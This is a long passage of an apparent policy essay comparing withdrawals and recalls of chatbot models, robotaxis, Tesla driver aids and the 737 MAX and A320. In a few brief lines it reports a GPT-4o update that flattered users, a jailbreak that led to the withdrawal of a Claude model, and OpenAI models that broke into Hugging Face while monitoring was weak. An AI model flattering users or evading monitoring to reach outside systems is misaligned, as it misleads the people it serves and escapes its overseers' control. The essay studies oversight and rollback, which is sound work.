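Outsiders can observe the dates of changes, successive versions of published rules, and which tests a company reports or leaves out. They can also measure false positives by asking the same harmless questions before and after an update. Misses, where a harmful request gets through, are not safe for outsiders to measure, because a researcher who sends a chatbot hundreds of requests for help with a pathogen may lose her account and, if the safeguards fail, will have obtained dangerous instructions. The developer, or testers it authorises, must therefore supply the data on misses. A developer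 may reasonably worry that a detailed list of misses would guide attackers, but it could publish one overall miss rate for the old classifier and one for the new without revealing which queries get through.

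## Self-driving cars suspended and recalled

Companies that run self-driving cars on American roads control less of the evidence than chatbot developers do, because they have to report crashes and regulators can demand their data. Regulators can also suspend a permit or press for a recall. The main constraint on these cars is a human driver who watches the road. Robotaxi companies remove the driver, while Tesla keeps one but has changed how strictly its cars check that the driver is paying attention.

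In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking away. Uber stopped its road tests at once, which set the precedent for withdrawing a self-driving car. Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there a week later, and Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December under tighter limits.

### The collision that cost Cruise its permit

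In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed two rivals, Cruise and Waymo, to expand their driverless taxi services in San Francisco. According to KQED, General Motors owned Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo. The city had asked the commission to make the cars meet safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's 2023 statement on the DMV's suspension of Cruise vehicles. About a week after the vote, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet in the city.

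Each company had reason to grow before the other took the market, and Cruise was also looking to operate abroad. FI Showroom's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023) notes that General Motors was announcing a driverless service in Japan with Honda just as California acted against Cruise. These plans show that the company was expanding quickly, but not that haste caused what happened next.

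On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi and fled. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was under the car, so the taxi pulled over to the side of the road, which usually makes a crash scene safer, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later wrote in its order that Cruise had failed to disclose the car's second movement, which had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection but had not told the officials about the dragging.

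The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October, effective immediately. Cruise learned of the decision that morning and stopped its driverless cars in San Francisco the same day. The cars had kept running for 22 days after the collision. The DMV might have acted sooner if it had known all the facts about the collision on 3 October.

According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, the suspension had no set length. The department gave Cruise a list of steps towards reinstatement and would decide whether the company had completed them. Cruise could still test its cars in California, but only with a safety driver, a constraint the DMV had earlier allowed it to remove.

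### How the suspension became permanent

California's order did not apply in other states, but two days later Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless cars across the country, saying it wanted to rebuild public trust. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to correct the software that had made the taxi pull over. The recall fixed the known fault but did not restore the permits, because the DMV had also concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A regulator that doubts a company's account of an accident has little reason to accept its assurance that only one behaviour needs fixing.

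The DMV's suspension ended Cruise's driverless service in California, and Cruise itself halted the service elsewhere. The company returned to some roads in 2024 with safety drivers but never resumed driverless service. Waymo kept operating throughout, so Cruise lost ground to its main rival during its long absence. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and an increasingly competitive market.

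### Tesla's recall of two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, examined 956 crashes of cars with the system. It set aside about half, mostly because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the remaining 467:

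| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 |

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did so much of the driving that it encouraged drivers to trust it, but didn't check their attention well enough for a system that needed constant supervision. The agency concluded that this mismatch had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

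In December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of those it had on American roads. The recall consisted of a software update, and Autopilot remained available. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes:

- an optional way to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever, which makes it clearer when the system has switched off
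- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two models

The one-week suspension was the only measure that took Autopilot away from anyone, and it applied only to drivers who had already misused it. This is a sensible form of rollback because it doesn't affect careful drivers, but it works only if the car detects misuse.

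Tesla updated the cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90 percent had been updated by 1 May 2024 and 98.8 percent by January 2026.

### Whether the Autopilot update worked

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and on the same day opened a new one into whether the recall had fixed the problem. It had already identified 20 crashes of updated cars. Its test centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when warnings began between updated and older cars. The one-pull option was off by default in cars that got it through the recall, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

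After delivering the remedy, Tesla had also changed part of it by adjusting the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot. NHTSA asked the company to explain why, but did not specify in its letter whether the change made the checks stricter or looser.

Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, took the letter as a sign that the recall had done little. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* quotes his view that Tesla "tried to do the least possible remedy" to see what it could get away with. The camera test supports his view as it applies to drivers who cover the camera. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because about two million cars would have some crashes even if the update had halved the crash rate. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the update,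 to calculate that rate. The inquiry has no reported conclusion.

### Texting behind the wheel

Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which obeys traffic signals and changes lanes but still requires an attentive driver. Users have long asked for fewer reminders to pay attention. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that one user suggested ending the alerts about keeping hands on the wheel for people with more than 10,000 miles on the system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and said an update was coming. NHTSA then began looking into the possible removal of the alerts.

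Ten thousand miles of driving is a poor basis for trusting the system. If it made a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles, about 90 percent of drivers would reach 10,000 miles without seeing one. They would have learned to relax even though the mistake would be no less likely on their next trip.

Musk went further in November 2025, when he told shareholders that Tesla would soon allow people to text while the system drove. TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows* reports that he said the company would check its safety data first, "but we will allow you to text and drive". He had announced the decision before the company checked the data. When a customer asked a month later whether the latest version allowed texting, Musk replied that it did, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts considered this illegal, and that Tesla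 was then offering North American owners a 30-day free trial of the system.

Tesla's driver monitoring also seems to have loosened. In *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving’s ability to let you text and drive*, a road test reposted by Longport, a driver could look at a phone in some traffic without any alert, though alerts appeared in heavy congestion. One informal test can't establish how much looser the monitoring had become, but the result fits what Musk said.

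NHTSA's findings about the same system make this loosening hard to defend. In October 2025 the agency had opened an investigation of 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations, along with several crashes. In March 2026 it escalated a separate investigation into how the system performs when glare, dust or fog impairs its cameras. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA (2026) found that the system had failed to detect the poor visibility or had warned the driver only immediately before impact. Drivers depend more on that warning when they are reading a message.

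By September 2026, NBC News had found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, according to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026). Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government whether it had tested Tesla's safeguards against covered cameras, sunglasses and hats. Posted videos can't show how common this behaviour is or whether it has increased. Tesla could supply better evidence, but Europe approved Full Self-Driving based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at* (Popa, 2026).

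### Waymo's cars and school buses

Waymo's cars have no driver to monitor, and the company has usually corrected faults one behaviour at a time while its taxis kept running. The most persistent fault involves school buses. Drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. The update was meant to improve the cars, but it unintentionally removed, in effect, a safety constraint.

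On 22 September, in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel drove around the front of a stopped bus and passed close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It did not decide to call the change a recall until 2 December, so the public heard of the recall after Waymo had finished it.

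The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that five of the 19 occurred after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix, since Waymo had only begun to install it that day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused to suspend service, saying it believed the updates were sufficient.

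Waymo had some grounds for staying on the road. It reported no collisions from the fault, and before deciding on the recall its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. But the district had asked Waymo to pause for only a few hours a day, which would have protected children until the company could show that the fix worked, at the cost of some fares.

### The school-bus fix a year later

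Waymo cars kept passing school buses after the update. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. That month, NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars, about three quarters of the fleet Waymo owns. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

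This shows that the fix was incomplete, though it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA then had nearly a year to find later incidents. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 36 in the nine school months that followed (invented numbers). Then 64 percent would have come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen from ten a month to four. Outsiders could make this calculation with the real totals if they also knew how much the fleet had grown.

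Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, and later updates may have worked where the first one did not. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

The school-bus recall was Waymo's fourth in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, and came as the company was preparing to enter several new cities. By October 2026, Waymo reportedly planned to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If errors per mile and miles per car stayed the same, there would be five times as many incidents.

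### Floods and freeways

Waymo was more willing to restrict its cars in two recalls in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that this was temporary and that Waymo was still developing a permanent fix on 6 May. Waymo could have restricted its cars during school hours in Austin in a similar way.

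The second recall concerned freeways. Six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving, gave its cars better information about closures, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The first fix had dealt mainly with the kind of failure seen in Phoenix.

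Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day but continued to offer rides on other roads. This time it promised to find the root causes before returning to freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Waymo decided when its cars were ready to return, and its report to NHTSA gives no test result that they had to achieve.

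### What each withdrawal took away

| Case | What stopped | Who decided | How quickly | Basis for a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | All driverless cars in California | State regulator | 22 days after the collision, same day as the order | No driverless return |
| Tesla Autopilot | Use by drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings | Tesla, after meetings with NHTSA | 90 percent of cars updated in under five months | A week's wait for the driver |
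| Waymo, school buses | Driving on after stopping for a bus, in most cases at best | Waymo | Eight weeks after the first known incident | Service never stopped |
| Waymo, flooding | Driving where and when floods were likely | Waymo | Same day | Permanent fix still in development in May 2026 |
| Waymo, freeways | Freeway driving | Waymo | One day after the Bay Area incidents | Software update, about five weeks later |

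Waymo could act within a day on floods and freeways partly because it owns its cars and can control where they go. Narrow restrictions also cost less than a general halt, so a company has less reason to delay them, but they only address faults the company already understands. California's suspension covered faults that nobody had found yet, much as grounding an aircraft does, but it also prevented every trip that Cruise's cars would have completed safely.

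Who made each decision affected how the company recovered from it. Cruise had to satisfy a regulator that no longer trusted it, while Waymo judged its own fixes and NHTSA questioned the results afterwards. Waymo's arrangement gets a good fix onto the road sooner, but it also means that a bad fix is tested on the public, as happened with schoolchildren in Austin in January 2026.

### Why a software recall is hard to verify

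A company that sends a software update to its self-driving cars can easily prove that the cars received it, but it may take months of driving to find out whether they now behave safely. Replacing a faulty airbag is easier to check, because the mechanic can show the owner the new part and an inspector can test a sample of the replacements.

Waymo's cars received 12 citations for the school-bus fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, while driving about 2 million miles a week. That is roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. If the fix had done nothing, there would still have been a 19 percent chance of a week without a citation, and a 3 percent chance of two in a row. Two weeks without a citation would therefore be good evidence of some improvement. Waymo installed the fix in less than two weeks, but it would have needed about 18 weeks of term-time driving without a citation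 to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen by nine tenths.

Tesla's update is even harder to assess because its effect depends on how drivers respond. A driver might look up at the first louder warning but stop paying attention by the fiftieth, as the people who tested Claude Code did with approval prompts. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla whether it had tested the changes on human participants and how many crashes it expected each change to prevent.

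Companies also keep changing their software after a recall. Tesla altered the sensitivity of one of its new checks within months, and a routine update caused Waymo's school-bus fault. A car that a regulator tests in spring may be running different software by autumn. The regulator would have to repeat its tests after each important update, or require the company to report changes to anything that was part of a recall.

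NHTSA sometimes accepts a software fix. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a feature that lets Tesla owners move their cars remotely, after several updates improved the cars' detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency found the incidents too rare and too minor to justify further action. None involved a major crash, an airbag deployment or a tow. Any remaining faults were likely to cause only minor damage, so the agency could tolerate some doubt about whether the updates had removed them all. It can tolerate much less doubt about a car that drives past a school bus while children are getting off.

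## The Boeing 737 MAX grounding and the Airbus A320 software reversal

Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft until its operator has made a specified change, whereas recalled cars usually stay on the road until their makers fix them. They do this mainly through airworthiness directives, legally binding orders to inspect, repair or modify a type of aircraft by a deadline. In an emergency, a regulator can issue one without the usual consultation.

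The Boeing 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after its first fatal crash. Regulators grounded it after a second crash, and it stayed out of service in the United States for about 20 months. In November 2025, by contrast, airlines corrected a flight-control fault on thousands of Airbus A320-family aircraft within days.

### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The MAX, which entered service in 2017, updates a 1960s design with larger, more efficient engines. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount these engines higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down.

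MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX has a sensor on each side to measure it, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. One faulty sensor could therefore start a dangerous cycle:

1. The sensor wrongly indicates that the angle is too large.
2. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and the nose drops.
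3. The pilots bring the nose back up.
4. The sensor reading is still wrong, so MCAS pushes the nose down again.

Pilots could break the cycle with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, but they first had to work out what was happening. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, assumed they would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic", according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

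One pilot's slow response was a good reason to test more pilots, though it doesn't show how often they would fail. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed. This was premature relaxation because Boeing let MCAS do more without checking that pilots could still cope when it went wrong.

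### Competition and the simulator

Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. The following month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing then changed its plan, and by August it had launched the re-engined 737. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

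Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. The goal was reasonable in itself, since skipping the training saves airlines money and pilots can make fewer mistakes in a familiar cockpit. But Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

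The committee found that this goal affected what Boeing disclosed. In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. They later approved computer-based training that the agency expected to take about two hours.

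Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes. These documents show that Boeing had a strong commercial motive and withheld important information, but not that anyone knowingly accepted a crash to make a sale. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual. The engineer who approved the redesign said he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

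### Two crashes and the decision in between

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to use the two switches, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention the switches. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing how the previous crew had kept control. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

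The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on 7 November. It changed the instructions to pilots but left MCAS as it was and did not name the system, because the FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later, after they asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet and kill more than 2,900 people. It still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software. The estimate was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it may appear, because it covered decades of flying by a much larger fleet. If, to use hypothetical numbers, the fleet averaged 4,000 aircraft over 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 8,000 aircraft-years of service. About 300 aircraft flying for the 132 days between the two crashes add up to roughly 108 aircraft-years,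 so the chance of another crash in that time would have been a little over 1 percent.

A regulator might accept that risk for a few months if it trusted the estimate. But that estimate depends on how often pilots recover from the fault, and one of the two Lion Air crews that faced it had already failed to recover. The other crew had needed help from a third pilot.

On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 people.

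China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March, and Canada on 13 March. The FAA had said it lacked the data to justify a grounding, but it issued its own order later that day after finding similarities between the crashes. In all, regulators grounded 387 aircraft.

### The return of the MAX

Many people expected a quick software fix, but investigators found more problems while the aircraft was grounded. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, on condition that operators made several changes:

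- MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and pilots can overcome it by pulling back on the controls.
- An alert tells pilots when the sensors disagree. Boeing had known since 2017 that this alert did not work on most MAXs.
- Operators reroute wiring that controls the stabiliser.
- Pilots train in a simulator before they fly the aircraft.

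Other regulators made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

By January 2020, the crisis had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. The largest discount it could have owed Southwest was about 2 percent of that. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or about $2.3 million a day in total.

### The A320 fault of 2025

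On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the problem after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigator BEA. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, as AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports.

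Airbus found a weakness in a computer that helps control the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the aircraft's nose. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), the technical notice it sent to airlines that day, traced the problem to software version L104. In the worst case, the fault could move the elevators sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The notice told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight.

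The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the change compulsory the same day with *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025), which took effect at the end of 29 November. From then on, an affected aircraft could fly only to reach a place where mechanics could fix it, without passengers and in at most three flights. The directive also banned airlines from reinstalling L104 on those aircraft.

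Reuters reported in *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) that the order affected about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the global A320-family fleet. Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. Mechanics could load the previous software between flights on many aircraft, but ch-aviation, an airline news service, understood that older aircraft needed new hardware.

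| | 737 MAX | A320 family |
|---|---|---|
| Event that revealed the fault | Crash that killed 189 people | Brief drop that injured 22 people |
| Time until US regulators ordered aircraft grounded or fixed | 135 days | 29 days |
| Aircraft affected | 387 | About 6,000 |
| Remedy | New software, rewiring and pilot training | Mostly a return to earlier software |
| Time until aircraft could fly again | About 20 months in the US | About three days for nearly all |

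### Why the Airbus reversal was faster

Airbus could return to earlier software because it had established that L103+ and all earlier versions for that computer were free of the fault, and airlines had already flown with them. Boeing had no such version of the MAX. It had strengthened MCAS in 2016 to meet certification requirements on how the aircraft behaves near a stall, and restoring the weaker MCAS would have left those requirements unmet. Boeing therefore had to design a new version and persuade regulators that it was safe.

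Going back to old software can have drawbacks too. Airbus' notice describes L104 as supporting "safety beyond standard", so airlines may have lost some safety improvements when they removed it. They could accept that loss because the older software had already been good enough to fly with.

The change was also narrow and cheap. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the American version of the order, estimated three hours of work and $255 in labour for each aircraft. About 550 American aircraft needed the change, for a total of $140,250, excluding parts and cancelled flights. Regulators can reasonably demand such a change on weaker evidence than they would need for a long grounding. EASA acted even though it described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" in the JetBlue incident.

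It helped that the A320 order was compulsory, but so was the order the FAA issued in 2018 after the Lion Air crash. The A320 order worked better because it removed the faulty software, while the 2018 order relied on pilots to deal with the fault. The A320 order also applied to every airline with affected aircraft, so none could win passengers by continuing to fly with L104 while competitors stopped to make repairs.

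Finding the fault took much longer than removing it. A320s flew with L104 for 29 days after the JetBlue incident, and another severe solar event in that time could have caused a worse incident. Replacing the emergency order took even longer. EASA consulted the public in April 2026 and in July issued *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which keeps the ban on L104 for the affected aircraft but permits later computers without the fault.

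### Where the comparison with AI fails

OpenAI did something similar in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and restored the previous version. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do this without sending mechanics to thousands of machines. But the speed of the A320 reversal also depended on features of aviation that AI lacks.

Aircraft have certified designs and detailed maintenance records. A mechanic can tell from the part number on an A320's computer whether it contains L104, and Airbus' notice lists the aircraft configurations that had to stop using that version. An AI agent's behaviour, however, depends on the model and on the instructions, tools and permissions that each customer adds, so restoring an older model might fix one customer's agent and break another's. The developer may know which model is running but not which customers have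 connected it to a payment system.

Engineers can also specify what a flight-control computer should do with a given set of readings, then check whether radiation changes the result. Nobody has a comparable specification for every conversation a chatbot might have. If a new model flatters users too much, its predecessor may flatter them less but give worse medical advice, so the developer would have to test for both problems before calling the older model safe.

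The A320 directive specified the software airlines needed to legally fly their aircraft again, whereas the order against Fable 5 did not specify a test that would allow the model to return. A regulator could write a clearer order for AI, but would first need to identify a safe version or a measurable standard.

Certification does not guarantee safety either. The FAA had certified the MAX, and a draft internal review after the first crash found that Boeing had broken none of the agency's rules. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had done much of the checking. One of them asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with that weakness. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

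## When autonomy can be withdrawn after a failure

Companies and regulators have usually managed to switch a system off within days of deciding to, but they have found it harder to keep it off until someone has fixed the fault.

| What was withdrawn | Who could order it | Time to withdraw | Time out of service | What users fell back on | Did the old permission return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, or the Commerce Department on disputed authority | Under 5 hours from the formal order | 19 days | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, with a stricter classifier |
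| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, 2026 | OpenAI | Not published | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs and existing models | Yes, with more monitoring and isolation |
| GPT-4o's flattering update, April 2025 | OpenAI | Began 3 days after release | Permanent | The previous version | No |
| GPT-4o itself, August 2025 | OpenAI | Same day | Up to 5 days | GPT-5 | Yes, for paying users |
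| Cruise's driverless permits, 2023 | California DMV | Same day as the order | Permanent | Waymo and human drivers | No |
| Tesla Autopilot, for drivers who ignored warnings | Tesla, under pressure from NHTSA | Under 5 months to update 90 percent of cars | 1 week per driver | Driving unaided | Yes, automatically |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | FAA and other regulators | Same day as the order | About 20 months in the US | Other aircraft | Yes, with new software and pilot training |
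| Airbus A320 software L104, 2025 | EASA and other regulators | About 3 days for nearly all aircraft | Permanent on affected aircraft | Earlier software | No |

Restoring a withdrawn permission is not necessarily a failure. The 737 MAX returned to service with software that compares two sensors, but GPT-4o was restored unchanged. The table omits systems so entrenched that nobody tried to withdraw them, so it probably makes withdrawal look easier than it is.

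### Switching off and keeping off

Central hosting lets a company switch a system off quickly, as it did for Anthropic and OpenAI. Legal authority can also make this fast. California's DMV could stop Cruise's cars without owning them, because Cruise could not lawfully run them without a permit. The decision was usually the slow part, taking 22 days after the Cruise collision and 135 days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash.

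Whether a system stays off depends largely on what people can use instead and who wants it back. Airlines had no reason to want L104 back, because their planes could fly the same routes with the earlier software. GPT-4o's users also had a substitute, but many disliked it, and they were paying OpenAI, which would decide whether to bring GPT-4o back. By February 2026 few people still chose GPT-4o, and OpenAI retired it despite protests.

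Airlines had more money at stake in the Boeing 737 MAX than ChatGPT's users had in GPT-4o, but the aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months because the airlines could not overrule the regulators. OpenAI bore the cost of its training pause and decided when to end it.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude followed a contract dispute rather than a failure, but it shows the difference between replacing a model and adapting the people and systems that rely on it. Most federal agencies had to stop using Claude at once, but the Pentagon got six months because the model was already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer. Capacity's *Replacing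 Claude could take 18 months* reports that Defense Department users estimated the replacement could take that long, mostly to retrain tools, rebuild connections to other software and revalidate systems.

Those users liked Claude, so they had a reason to give a high figure, and their conduct is better evidence. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some military users were delaying the switch and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. The Pentagon had full authority over its own networks but still needed the cooperation of people who wanted the model back. Its leaders held firm, and on 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

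### Collingridge's dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology only before they know its harms. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, introduced it in a 1980 book. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its *control cost*.

Fable 5 fits the early half of the dilemma because the model was three days old and easy to withdraw, but nobody had yet established how serious the jailbreak was. The Boeing 737 MAX fits the later half. By January 2020 the crisis had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, or about $49 million for each grounded aircraft, though that sum covers more than the repairs.

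The A320 is a counterexample. Its fleet was even more entrenched than the MAX fleet when the fault came to light, and the order affected about fifteen times as many aircraft as the MAX grounding. Yet the FAA estimated that the labour needed to comply would cost only $255 per aircraft. One part of an entrenched technology can still be easy to replace, provided someone has kept a working earlier version of that part.

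The MAX is also a counterexample to the claim that people learn of the harm too late. A Boeing test pilot experienced the danger in a simulator in 2012, five years before the aircraft entered service, when a design change would have been far cheaper. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. In both cases the company had an early warning and a commercial reason to discount it. That problem may be easier to correct than ignorance.

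*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests Collingridge's dilemma against several decades of experience and concludes that it is real but seldom disabling. Regulators have done well with new technologies whose harms were familiar, such as known pollutants, although they often let the pollution spread before they caught up. They have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where rare accidents are hard to predict. In both industries, competent organisations run a limited number of facilities or standardised machines, engineers add several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly. The article concedes that a few decades with few deaths may be too short a record for judging rare catastrophes.

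The same article counts AI among the technologies that are hard to control, because the term covers many different uses and risks. But some AI failures are familiar. An agent that deletes a database does the same damage as a careless administrator who deletes it, and backups help in both cases.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer gives up central hosting when it releases an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. The company could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with its predecessor, but it could not recall the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

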